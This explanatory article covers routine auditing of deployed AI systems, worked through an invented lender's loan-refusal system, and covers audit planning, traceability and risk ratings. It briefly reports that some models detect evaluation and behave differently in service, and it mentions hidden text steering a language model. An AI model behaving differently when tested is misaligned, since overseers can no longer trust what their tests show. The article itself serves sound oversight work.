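# Routine Auditing of AI Systems in Operation: Audit Plans and the Explanation of Individual Outputs

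## What a routine audit of a running AI system is

A routine audit of an AI system is a planned, recurring examination of a system that an organisation already uses in its daily work. The auditor compares what the system does with criteria set down beforehand, such as a law, a company policy or a limit on errors, and writes up the findings. The auditor also checks whether anyone can establish how a particular output was produced. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems in decisions about people, and those systems keep changing after release.

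The practice takes much of its vocabulary from financial auditing and quality management. AI specialists do not yet use it consistently, and several terms are easy to confuse without a concrete system as an example.

### A lender's system

The lender in this example is invented, and so are all its figures. It receives 40,000 loan applications a month and refuses 10,000 of them. Each refusal passes through five parts of the system:

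1. Applicant data. The application form supplies income, employment and the size of the loan, and a credit bureau supplies the record of past debts.
2. Scoring model. A statistical model turns these data into one number, an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. A number below the lender's cut-off means a refusal.
3. Policy lookup. A search tool retrieves the passages of the lender's written policy that bear on the case.
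4. Language model. A text-generating model, which the lender rents from an outside company, drafts the refusal letter from the data, the score and the retrieved passages.
5. Human officer. A loan officer reads the draft, then sends it, corrects it or overturns the refusal.

Because the scoring model produces the refusal and the language model writes the reasons, the design does not guarantee that the reasons in the letter are the ones that lowered the score.

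The outside company is the provider of the language model, and the lender is its deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work. The applicant is an affected person, who may never use the system.

### Audit, monitoring, evaluation

The International Organization for Standardization's current guidance, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria. Evidence means records, statements of fact and other information that a second person could verify. A finding is the result of comparing that evidence with a criterion. One criterion at the lender might be that at least 99% of refusal letters name the factor that lowered the score most. A reviewer from outside the lending team would carry out an audit by comparing letters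 with score records and reporting the result against that figure.

Monitoring is the operator's own continuous measurement of the running system. The lender's dashboard shows the share of applications refused each day, normally one in four, and alerts staff when it passes 30 per cent. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment and lists its relationship to auditing among the field's open questions. A workable distinction is that monitoring produces a stream of measurements, and an audit uses them as part of the evidence for a judgement. An auditor can find that 30 per cent was a poor choice of threshold, or that someone switched the alert off in June, neither of which would show on the dashboard.

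Evaluation measures how well a system performs a task, usually on prepared test cases. The lender's data scientists evaluate the scoring model when they run it on old loans and count how often it gave low scores to people who later defaulted. When a product team checks its own system, Diakopoulos (*Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026) prefers to call the work "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit, because the team lacks independence. ISO is less strict, asking for independence wherever practicable and accepting that a small organisation may not fully achieve it.

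### Auditability, traceability, explanation

Auditability depends on both the system and the organisation around it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent assessment against set standards, and counts documentation, traceable data and access to logs among its conditions. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's workings understandable to people. An auditor can test an opaque scoring model quite thoroughly if the lender has kept good records. But if the lender overwrites its policy document at every revision, an auditor cannot tell which wording the lookup supplied in March.

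Traceability is the narrower ability to link one output to the inputs, versions, settings and people that produced it. For a refusal letter, these are the applicant's data as they stood on the day, the version of each model, the cut-off then in force, the retrieved passages and the officer's name.

An explanation also gives the reason those inputs led to that result. The lender could hold a complete record of a refusal and still not know whether income or past debt counted more. A false explanation is harder to notice than a missing one. A fluent letter might cite a short employment history, and the applicant might find this plausible even though employment had almost no effect on the score. An explanation is faithful only if it names what determined the output. Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that misleading explanations could create "unjustified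 trust" in a system.

### All the outputs, or one of them

An audit of the lender's system must establish whether the system's outputs as a whole meet its criteria and how this particular refusal arose. Brundage and colleagues drew a similar distinction, observing that a developer or regulator may want to understand a model over its whole range of inputs, while a layperson may want to know why it made one prediction in their own case.

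A system can meet an audit criterion overall and still fail individual people. Suppose a reviewer reads all 10,000 refusal letters from one month and finds that 60 name the wrong factor. That is 0.6 per cent, within the 1 per cent limit, so the system meets the criterion. One of the 60 applicants then asks what happened. If the lender kept no record of the passages the lookup retrieved, nobody can say whether the error began in the lookup, the language model or an officer's correction.

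The reverse also happens. The lender might be able to reconstruct every refusal and explain each one faithfully, citing debts too high for the income or too many missed payments. Yet over the month it might refuse applicants over 60 twice as often as younger applicants with similar finances, which its own criteria forbid. An auditor could not find this in any single file, because the refusal rates have to be calculated from the whole set of decisions.

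A real case came close to the first pattern. In 2019, customers complained on social media that the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, treated women unfairly. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). According to Banking Dive, a trade publication, the regulator found no intentional discrimination against women in the credit decisions, but it did find deficient customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which had undermined customers' trust that the decisions were fair. The companies also dropped a rule that made approved applicants wait six months before appealing their credit terms. This was an investigation after complaints rather than a routine audit, but it shows that a favourable finding about decisions in general does not answer individual customers' questions.

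The answer about all outputs also depends on which criterion the auditor applies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group. The paper shows that one auditing tool, AVOIR, can confirm both claims.

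A small calculation shows how that is possible. Take 1,000 loan applicants from each of two towns, North and South. The model refuses 500 in North and 200 in South. In both towns, 60 per cent of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and so would 10 per cent of the accepted ones. A refusal therefore carries the same risk in either town, and the model passes a calibration criterion. Now count only the people who would have repaid. North has 650 of them, and the model refused 200, or 31 per cent. South has 800, and the model refused 80, or 10 per cent. Under a criterion of equal error rates, the same model fails badly. (A real lender could not make this count directly, since a refused applicant never gets a loan to repay.)

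### Origins in financial auditing

Auditors dealt with opaque computer systems long before machine learning. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, recount that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer", comparing inputs with outputs without examining the processing. This became harder to defend in the 1970s because of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the fraud at the Equity Funding Corporation, whose staff had filled its computer records with fictitious insurance policies. Companies built more internal controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine the systems directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then put greater weight on financial reporting and detecting fraud.

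Early audits of AI systems, such as ProPublica's work on COMPAS in 2016, often came from journalists and academics outside the companies concerned. Raji and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this. Outsiders could usually observe only a system's outputs, and they tended to arrive after the system had already harmed people. The remedy that they proposed in January 2020 was an internal audit before launch, which they called SMACTR after its five stages:

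- Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm.
- Mapping: they record who built which part and begin a list of possible failures.
- Artifact collection: they gather the documents on data, models and design, and note which are missing.
- Testing: they try out the risks that the earlier stages brought up.
- Reflection: they weigh the results against the company's declared principles and recommend what to do.

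Every stage leaves documents behind. The work, they wrote, is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

Three months later, Brundage and colleagues called for audit trails, which they defined as traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation and possibly also in its design and testing. They modeled these on the flight data recorder, which stores several types of data every second. Industries such as nuclear power already had standards specifying the required trails, but AI did not. They asked standards bodies to write such requirements for safety-critical uses of AI and to publish them free of charge.

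These two proposals contain most of the elements of a routine audit, but SMACTR ends when the system launches. The case for repeating the audit depends on what happens to the system after launch.

### Why a check before release does not suffice

Tests before release take place under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues point out that such tests cannot account for the variety of real use, and that an AI system may give different outputs for the same input. Researchers have also found that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so test results may differ from behaviour in service. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a precedent from outside AI, in which Volkswagen engineered its diesel cars to do well in emissions tests.

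Even if the lender's release test was honest and thorough, its result describes the system as it was on the day of the test, and at least four things change afterwards.

The inputs to a running AI system change. When interest rates rise, for example, a lender's scoring model receives applications from people whose debts and reasons for borrowing differ from those of the applicants it learned from. A change over time in the inputs, the system or its users that affects performance is called drift. It is hard to detect, partly because the true answers arrive late or not at all, as Rao and colleagues note. The lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

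The outside company may replace the language model that the lender tested with a newer one, which changes the letters even though nobody at the lender has changed anything. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check that new features fit their own policies.

Staff alter the cut-off, the written policy and the standing instructions to the language model. A small edit can affect distant parts of a machine-learning system, because the system mixes its data sources together. Raji and colleagues quote an engineers' maxim, "Change Anything Change Everything", to describe this.

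Users' behaviour changes as well. In the first weeks, the loan officers read every draft carefully. After months of good drafts, they may approve each one in a few seconds, which removes the human check that the release test relied on. One workshop participant called such changes "interpretive drift" and asked how anyone could document them.

AI systems still need an audit before deployment. Diakopoulos considers such audits particularly necessary for rare or high-risk situations, and an audit in operation finds harm only after someone has suffered it. Repairs are also harder once a system is live. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that the operator must then correct it at short notice, which rules out retraining the whole model. The audit before deployment also provides the baseline an auditor needs to recognise a later decline.

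### What there is to examine

Rao and colleagues' six monitoring categories give the most useful overview of what an auditor could look at in a running system. The researchers based the categories on three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants, and on a review of 87 papers. The right-hand column of the table below applies each category to the lender.

| Category | Question | What an auditor could examine at the lender |
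|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether low scores still go with missed payments; whether letters name the right factor |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours when the credit bureau's data failed to arrive, and what happened to applications in those hours |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often officers change a draft; whether applicants understand the letter |
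| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Hidden text in an application that could steer the language model; who is able to move the cut-off |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Whether refusals and letters satisfy lending law and the lender's own policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether refusals pile up in particular districts over several years |

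Vadlamani and colleagues have since turned the list, almost one for one, into six kinds of audit. The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a letter that names the wrong factor is a fault of functionality and may also break the law. Operational and compliance monitoring took up a smaller share of both the workshops and the literature. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshops than of the papers, and the NIST report suggests that research may have neglected the subject.

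The list covers what to audit but not how, since most of the NIST report describes gaps and unsolved problems. It mostly concerns a system's behaviour over many outputs and has no category for single outputs. The report touches on these in a passage on the limited visibility of models' inner workings, where a workshop participant asks, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" An auditor who uses the table to draw up an audit plan therefore has to add the reconstruction of individual refusals as a separate item.

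## How an audit plan is drawn up from a system's risks

The lender's system contains far more than auditors have time to examine, so they work from an audit plan, which is an approved schedule of who will examine what, when, with what access and why. In risk-based planning, the auditors estimate what could go wrong without any precautions (the inherent risk), allow for the precautions already in place, and spend most of their time where the remaining risk (the residual risk) is greatest.

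Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide the work into five stages in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Their examples concern cyberattacks and stolen model files because they wrote for developers of the most capable AI models. But the stages follow the general standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association, and suit a lender just as well.

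| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the organisation | Strategic plans, board papers, published policies, regulatory filings | An account of its aims, its surroundings and how much risk its board accepts |
| 2. Identify and rate the risks | Incidents, near misses, test results, earlier audits | A risk register, ranked by likelihood and impact |
| 3. List the auditable units | The register, system documents, knowledge of who runs which control | An inventory of everything the auditors could examine separately |
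| 4. Write the plan | The register, the inventory, the staff time available | A schedule that the board approves |
| 5. Carry it out and report | The plan, and access to records, systems and staff | Findings, recommendations and proof of repairs |

The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (2025) notes that auditors may work on several of these stages at once and that priorities can change at any time as new information comes in. Some audits go into the plan regardless of risk. Financial services regulators, for example, may require certain audits at fixed intervals, and these take up days that could go to other audits.

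### Rating the lender's risks

The lender's auditor begins by reading the strategy, the board minutes and the lending policy, and learns that the board wants fast decisions and will accept some bad loans, but not discrimination. The auditor then talks to staff to learn what the documents leave out. The IIA recommends informal contact as well as formal interviews, because people may over time raise concerns that they would not mention in a meeting.

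The risk register comes next. Gomez and colleagues' sample register has five entries, each with a rating and a trend arrow, but only two give the date of the last assessment. Misuse of a model for a catastrophic cyberattack scores 15 and is rising. A safety test's failure to detect a dangerous capability scores 10, is also rising, and is one of the three entries without a date. If a company already keeps such a register, the IIA allows the company's auditors to rely on it only after they have checked it and found the company's risk management effective.

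A rating usually combines likelihood and impact. According to the IIA, any scale will do as long as specific criteria define its levels. The lender uses five levels for each. Likelihood is the chance that a fault occurs during the year, with level 2 meaning 5 to 20 per cent, level 3 meaning 20 to 50 per cent, and level 4 meaning 50 to 90 per cent. Impact is the number of applicants affected, with level 2 meaning 10 to 100 and level 4 meaning 1,000 to 10,000. The auditor multiplies the two levels to get a score.

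| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal letters give wrong reasons, beyond the 1 per cent limit | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| The system refuses one group more often than similar applicants | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The provider changes the language model unannounced | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Entries are missing from the decision log | 2 | 2 | 4 |

These are residual ratings, so they depend on the lender's precautions. The supplier change is rated low impact only because managers expect the loan officers to notice strange letters before a hundred have gone out. The IIA warns that managers tend to think in terms of residual risk, and that auditors have to consider whether the precautions work. If the officers now approve drafts in a few seconds, the impact rating of 2 should be higher.

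### From risks to auditable units

An auditable unit is anything an auditor could examine separately, such as a model, a data feed, a team or an incident procedure. Auditors call the full list of these units the audit universe. The list can include an outside supplier if the organisation has the right to audit that supplier, so the lender should check its contract with the language model's provider before adding the provider.

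Gomez and colleagues find the units by tracing how a risk would turn into harm. For the risk that the lender gives a wrong reason, the chain runs from the credit bureau's data through the score, the retrieved policy passages and the draft letter to the officer's check and the applicant's complaint. At each link the auditor asks what would stop the fault there, and each answer is a candidate unit. Some units protect against several risks. For example, the complaints desk might be the first to hear of both wrong reasons and unequal refusals.

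A chain begins from a risk that somebody has already thought of. The auditor can also map the system onto its lifecycle, which can expose forgotten parts. An early version of this method, in *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024), divides the life of a machine-learning system into formalisation (what the system is for and how to judge it), data management, model management and deployment. Each step has its own expected documents and responsible people. The auditor selects the steps that matter and takes the questions for those steps from a database of risk questions adapted from a European Commission checklist.

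On the lender's map, formalisation covers the cut-off, and the evidence is the paper in which managers justified it. Data management covers the credit bureau's feed, with its contract and error reports. Model management covers the scoring model's version history and the standing instructions to the language model. Deployment covers the policy lookup, the officers' review and the complaints desk, and the evidence is logs, correction rates and complaint files.

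Benbouzid and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One recommended settings for a safety component to engineers, who made the final choice. The auditors left out data management because the data came from an older system that had already been closely examined. The questions about users led them to ask whether the engineers relied too heavily on the top recommendation. Nobody could tell, because the system did not log which settings the engineers chose. The auditors recommended logging the choices and running a trial with the recommendations in shuffled order, to see whether engineers still picked the first one.

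The other system was the vision module of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises and stops when a patient's face shows pain. It was still a research project, and its data and model work had not yet produced enough documents to audit. In the first pilot, by contrast, some of the data and models from development were no longer accessible.

The researchers coloured each lifecycle step according to whether they had audited it, had judged it irrelevant or could not audit it for lack of records. They proposed the share of audited steps as a measure of "audit coverage". This measure is rough, since a step counts as audited whether the check was cursory or thorough. The steps without records are probably the most useful part of the map, because they show which records the organisation must start keeping before the next audit. The evidence for the method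 is also thin, since it comes from two pilots, both inside the consortium that developed it.

*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) contains more detailed questions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned the checklist but does not necessarily share its views. Under the checklist, the auditor maps the model, the wider technical system that contains it, and the process that a case passes through until someone acts on the decision. The process matters at the lender because an applicant may complain after receiving the refusal letter, supply a missing payslip and get the loan.

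The checklist also traces possible bias through a loop that runs from the world to the data, the sample, the variables, the predictions and a decision, which in turn affects the world. If the lender refuses most applicants from one district, it will later have few repayment records from that district to learn from. Other questions can be copied almost unchanged into an audit file, such as whether each version of the component has a name, a date and a digital signature, and who is responsible for maintaining its links with third-party components. For each expected document, the auditor records its location or a justification for its absence. But many of the questions are about whether the organisation has documented something, and an organisation can document a task and still do it badly.

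### The joints between components

Every part of the lender's system can pass its own test while the letter is still wrong. The scoring model may separate good payers from bad ones very well, and the language model may write clear letters with no false statements about the applicant. But the language model may still attribute the decision to a factor that had little to do with the score. Separate tests of the two models would miss this fault because it is in the connection between them.

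Aircraft makers have audited such connections since the 1960s. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as a failure of integration. Boeing had put updated control software into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training to counter its errors. The aviation industry's rule is to test for a fault at the level where it occurs, which means testing the whole system for faults that occur at that level.

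Davis and colleagues wanted to know how far AI auditing had adopted this practice. They started from 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated the integration of a system as a central part of an audit. From these they derived three kinds of place where integration can go wrong, all of which exist at the lender:

- Between components of one system. The credit bureau might start to report debts in a new format that the scoring model misreads.
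- Between a system and its surroundings. Loan officers might treat the draft letter as a finished decision.
- Between several AI systems. The lender's scoring model and the rented language model meet here, and neither company sees both sides.

The last kind was the hardest to audit. Suppliers and customers usually assessed their risks separately and rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. Only about a quarter of the 58 documents described outside vendors as directly involved. A small company may also have little leverage over its supplier. Davis and colleagues cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost its access to the language model Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form.

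Of the documents, 65.5 per cent conceptualised or proposed an approach without applying an existing one. Few covered the faults that arise specifically where parts of a system connect. Only 10.3 per cent assessed compatibility, meaning whether the connecting parts work together properly, and 6.9 per cent assessed oversight, meaning whether someone has clear authority over what happens at the connection. Some were presented as audits of a whole system but measured only the accuracy of its model. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review leaves out two years of work in a fast-moving field. It gives an auditor a good list of places to look, but far fewer tested procedures.

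The lender's plan therefore needs an entry for the connection between the scoring model and the language model, as well as an entry for each model. The test for that connection has to follow real applications from the data to the letter.

### Model, system and governance audits

The units also need different kinds of audit. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, systems and governance, and each can find no faults where another would find a serious one.

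A model audit examines how a model behaves. At the lender, it would check whether low scores still go with missed payments and whether applicants with similar finances get similar scores. Because it examines the source of the risk directly, fixing a problem it finds improves every later decision. It is also the most expensive kind of audit, because it needs scarce specialists, and its results go out of date fastest. It doesn't cover the controls around the model, so it could approve an excellent scoring model even if anyone in the office could change the cut-off.

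A system audit examines how those controls (the logs, access rights, alerts and emergency procedures) work from day to day. Much of the method comes from ordinary IT auditing, and the results stay valid longer because infrastructure changes more slowly than models do. A system audit cannot measure the size of the problem that the controls have to contain. For example, the auditor may establish that officers would catch a wrong letter but not learn how many wrong letters the language model writes.

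A governance audit examines who may make which decisions, what information they base them on, and who can stop the system. It is cheap because it consists mostly of interviews and document review, and its findings stay valid longest. But it can miss technical failures when the paperwork is good. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident-handling policies, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them.

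*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides audits differently, into governance audits of the companies that develop generative AI, model audits before release, and application audits of the products that others build on the models. Most of the lender's work would be an application audit, and the lender would depend on the provider for the rest. The paper acknowledges that the three types overlap. For example, the collection of training data belongs to a governance audit, but an auditor who finds bias in a model's behaviour will have to look at the same data. It matters little which type of audit a unit is assigned to, provided that the plan covers it.

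### Writing the plan

The sample plan in Gomez and colleagues' paper has three lines:

- First quarter: 100 auditor-days on the tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, because this area has the highest residual risk and the risk is growing.
- Second quarter: 100 days on the classifiers that block harmful outputs.
- Third quarter: 80 days on incident response, which nobody has yet tested.

The first two are model audits and the third is a system audit. The sample contains no governance audit, although the paper presents all three levels as complementary. It also does not use a formula to derive the days from the risk scores.

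The lender has less time for audits. Its auditor works on AI half of the time, which comes to 130 working days a year, and holidays, training and meetings take 30 of them. The auditor reserves 20 of the remaining 100 days for requests and surprises, a common practice according to the IIA. The four scores add up to 40, so the other 80 days allow two days per point: 32 for wrong reasons, 24 for unequal refusals, 16 for supplier changes and 8 for the log.

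A plan that said only "audit the refusal letters, 32 days" would leave the auditor and the lending department to argue later about what counts as a failure and who must hand over the records. Written out in full, the line looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timing | Second quarter |
| Auditable unit | The connection between the scoring model and the refusal letters |
| Level and days | System audit, 32 days |
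| Criterion | At least 99 per cent of refusal letters name the factor that lowered the score most |
| Evidence | A sample of first-quarter letters with their score records, retrieved policy passages and officers' corrections; the standing instructions to the language model; complaints about reasons |
| Access | Read-only access to the decision log; a test copy of the scoring model; interviews with loan officers |
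| Owner | The head of consumer lending, who supplies the evidence and answers for repairs |
| Rationale | Highest score in the register; no earlier audit |

How much the audit can establish depends on the access entry. Gomez and colleagues sort information into four types: structural (organisation charts and policies), procedural (written procedures and system documents), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, test results and the models themselves). With only structural and procedural information, the lender's auditor could confirm that a rule about truthful reasons exists and looks sensible, but would need operational and technical information to check whether the letters comply with it. Technical information is the most sensitive, so a company may restrict access to it to a monitored room or a fixed period.

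Some criteria can come from existing standards. For the log audit, the lender could borrow from the Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for AI in public agencies. Its suggested measures include recording each change to a system's operation, who made it, under what authority and why, along with the version of the system. An auditor can take ten known changes to the cut-off and check whether the log contains all of this for each one.

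The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, proposes the finished plan, and the board or one of its committees approves it. The lender's own staff or an outside firm may then carry out the audits.

### Fieldwork and findings

For every control, the auditor asks whether it is well designed and whether people operate it as designed. Suppose the lender requires officers to compare each letter with the score record before sending it. If the record does not list the factors behind the score, the design fails and the software needs to change. If the record lists them but officers never open it, the design is sound but the operation fails, and officers need to change how they work.

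Auditors then state in the report how much confidence the evidence supports. They give reasonable assurance when they have enough suitable evidence for a firm conclusion, and limited assurance when, for example, the organisation withheld some of its records. In a sample finding of medium severity from Gomez and colleagues, a company's incident logs kept too little of each conversation for investigators to work out what had happened, because routine deletion had removed key data before the investigation began. The entry lists the likely consequence (repeat incidents), a recommendation to keep flagged sessions longer, management's response, a deadline and an owner. The finding stays open until the auditor has evidence that the problem was fixed. A similar finding at the lender would raise the likelihood rating for missing log entries in next year's register.

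### The trouble with multiplying ratings

The lender has divided up 80 days using scores calculated from ordinal ratings. Such ratings put things in order without fixing the distances between them, as places in a race do. A likelihood of 4 ranks above a likelihood of 2 but is not necessarily twice as great. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication has no defined meaning for such numbers. Writing "high" and "moderate" as 3 and 2 can make this easy to overlook.

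The lender could just as well have numbered its five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, since these keep the same order. The scores would then be 64, 32, 16 and 4, and the 80 days would split into about 44, 22, 11 and 3. The auditor's judgements about the risks are unchanged, but the log audit gets less than half as many days as before.

Multiplied or tabulated ratings can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard that uses a table to assign risk levels from frequency and severity, both leaks count as frequent. The ounce spill is rated negligible in severity, which makes it a medium risk, while the ten-pound spill is rated marginal or critical, which makes it a high risk. But an ounce five times an hour adds up to 840 ounces,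 or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much fuel as the leak rated high.

The lender can check its ranking because it defined its levels in numbers. Multiplying the chance of a fault by the number of applicants it would affect gives the expected number affected in a year. Using the bottom of each level gives the smallest expected number consistent with the ratings, and using the top gives the largest.

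| Risk | Score | Days | Expected applicants affected in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons | 16 | 32 | 500 to 9,000 |
| Unequal refusals | 12 | 24 | 200 to 5,000 |
| Supplier change | 8 | 16 | 5 to 90 |
| Missing log entries | 4 | 8 | 0.5 to 20 |

The upper two risks are larger than the lower two whatever the exact figures, but within each pair the ranges overlap, so the ratings don't determine which risk is larger. Suppose a closer look puts the chance of too many wrong letters at 60 per cent, with 1,200 applicants affected, and the chance of unequal refusals at 40 per cent, with 6,000 affected. The expected numbers are then 720 and 2,400, which makes unequal refusals more than three times as large a risk, yet the plan gives them eight fewer days. A wrongful refusal also does more harm than a wrong letter, and this is not reflected in a count of applicants. The scores also understate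 the difference between unequal refusals, at 12, and a supplier change, at 8. The ratio of the scores is one and a half, but even the closest figures in the table, 200 and 90, give a ratio above two, and it could be as high as a thousand. Krisper lists this squeezing of very different quantities into similar scores as range compression.

Rating tables are still popular. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. His most serious criticism was that they can do worse than chance when frequent faults tend to be mild and rare ones severe. This pattern is common wherever people have already dealt with the faults that were both frequent and severe.

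The usual reply is that ratings are an aid to judgement and nobody should follow them mechanically. The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) grants that risk matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. The IIA expects auditors to write down the reasons for their view of residual risk, especially where their judgement conflicts with a strict reading of the scores. The lender's log, for example, has the lowest score, but the other three audits draw their evidence from it, so the auditor should examine it first and note the reason in the plan.

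This reply is fair about the order of the audits. It is weaker on the split of days, where the lender did follow the scores mechanically, and two days per point has no justification beyond convenience. Krisper would replace ordinal scores altogether. The auditor would estimate a range for each quantity, and a computer would draw values from the ranges many thousands of times to show how likely losses of each size are. This takes more work and still relies on estimates, but the lender has already done part of it by defining its levels in numbers. It could keep the scores for a first sorting and estimate ranges only for the top two risks, which together take 56 of the 80 days. Krisper acknowledges that a risk missing from the list is hard to detect by either method. If one surfaces during the year, the lender can use its 20 reserve days for it.

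## How often to audit, and what triggers an extra audit

The lender's plan schedules the audit of refusal letters for the second quarter. If the auditor finishes in May and finds that the letters meet the 99 per cent criterion, the lender must decide how long it can rely on that finding and which events should trigger an extra audit. Different parts of the system need different intervals, because staff may edit the language model's instructions every week while the rules on who may overturn a refusal stay the same for years.

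### From development to retirement

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a policy recommendation from the University of Tokyo, divides a system's life into four phases. New development covers planning, a trial of the concept, building, testing and release. A functional change repeats some or all of these steps for a system already in use. Such changes are frequent with AI because a model's accuracy declines as the data change. Operation covers routine processing, watching for errors and dealing with failures. At disposal, the organisation gets rid of the data and programs it kept and tells users what they need to know.

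External auditors of ordinary software usually arrive after release. Ema and colleagues argue that an AI audit may also have to look back at the planning and trial stages, because it can be unclear whether the system should have been built at all. Internal auditors can join at the planning stage and help make the system easier to audit later.

| Phase | What the auditor examines at the lender | Evidence to save at the time |
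|---|---|---|
| Development | Whether managers had good grounds for the cut-off; whether the release tests covered the kinds of people who apply | Sources of the training data; test results; a copy of the approved scoring model |
| Change of function | Whether someone tested and approved the change; whether the version in service is the one they tested | Old and new versions of the models, instructions and policy; the approval; test results before and after |
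| Operation | Whether letters name the right factor; whether officers check them; whether anyone responds to alerts | Each applicant's data as they stood on the day; the score; the retrieved policy passages; the officer's corrections |
| Retirement | Whether the old system has really stopped deciding cases; whether the lender can still answer complaints about past refusals | Final versions and logs, for as long as applicants may complain |

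Some of this evidence disappears quickly. The credit bureau updates its files, so in September nobody can look up an applicant's debts as they stood in March. Once the provider withdraws a version of the language model, no later audit can test how that version wrote letters. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors confirm cryptographically that the model in service is identical to the one that passed its safety tests. One way is to compare fingerprints, which are short codes that a program computes from a file and that change if the file changes. This works only if someone took a fingerprint or kept the file when the model was tested.

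Retraining creates a similar difficulty. Ema and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning may give different outputs for the same input before and after further training. An auditor who runs a March application through the September model therefore gets the September model's output, which may differ from the one the applicant received in March. Before the lender retires the system, it should settle how to delete personal data while keeping enough to answer a complaint.

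### Revising the plan is not auditing

The lender decides separately how often to revise its audit plan and how often to audit each unit. Suppose the auditor reviews the plan in April and learns that the provider will replace the language model in July. The auditor raises the likelihood rating for a supplier change and moves those 16 days to August. Revising the plan takes an afternoon, but nobody learns anything new about the letters until the August audit.

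Revising an audit plan takes little effort, so it can happen more often than audits. Gomez and colleagues report that the IIA's standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and that its guidance recommends a review at least every quarter in a changing environment. They describe three approaches: an annual plan that stays fixed, an annual plan with scheduled revisions, and a plan that auditors update continuously as risks change. They consider an annual plan with scheduled revisions the minimum for developers of the most capable models. Continuous updating responds fastest to changes, but it requires staff and systems to monitor risks all the time.

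Their example of a fast-moving risk comes from the AI company Anthropic. In August 2025 it reported cyberattacks in which people using its model still closely directed the operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. An audit plan approved in July and not updated until the following summer would have been based on an outdated view of the threat for most of that time.

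### Annual, quarterly, unscheduled and continuous audits

Auditors usually examine high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Half-yearly or quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries, according to Gomez and colleagues, because a formal audit often takes several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting. Unscheduled reviews follow events that were not foreseen in the plan. In continuous auditing, software tests controls and risks automatically as the system runs.

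Such software does more than the lender's dashboard, which only counts refusals. Each night, it might compare the factor named in each of that night's letters with the score record and check that an officer had opened the record before sending the letter.

A rough calculation compares the benefit to the lender with the time spent auditing. Assume that an unnoticed change makes 3 per cent of refusal letters, or 300 a month, name the wrong factor, and that the change is equally likely to happen at any time of year. The full audit of the letters takes 32 days.

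| Frequency | Auditor's time | Average wait until an audit starts | Wrong letters sent in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 32 days a year | 6 months | 1,800 |
| Half-yearly | 64 days a year | 3 months | 900 |
| Quarterly | 128 days a year | 6 weeks | 450 |
| Unscheduled | Perhaps 10 days each | Depends on when someone notices | Depends on when someone notices |
| Continuous | Building and maintaining the software | Up to a day | About 10 |

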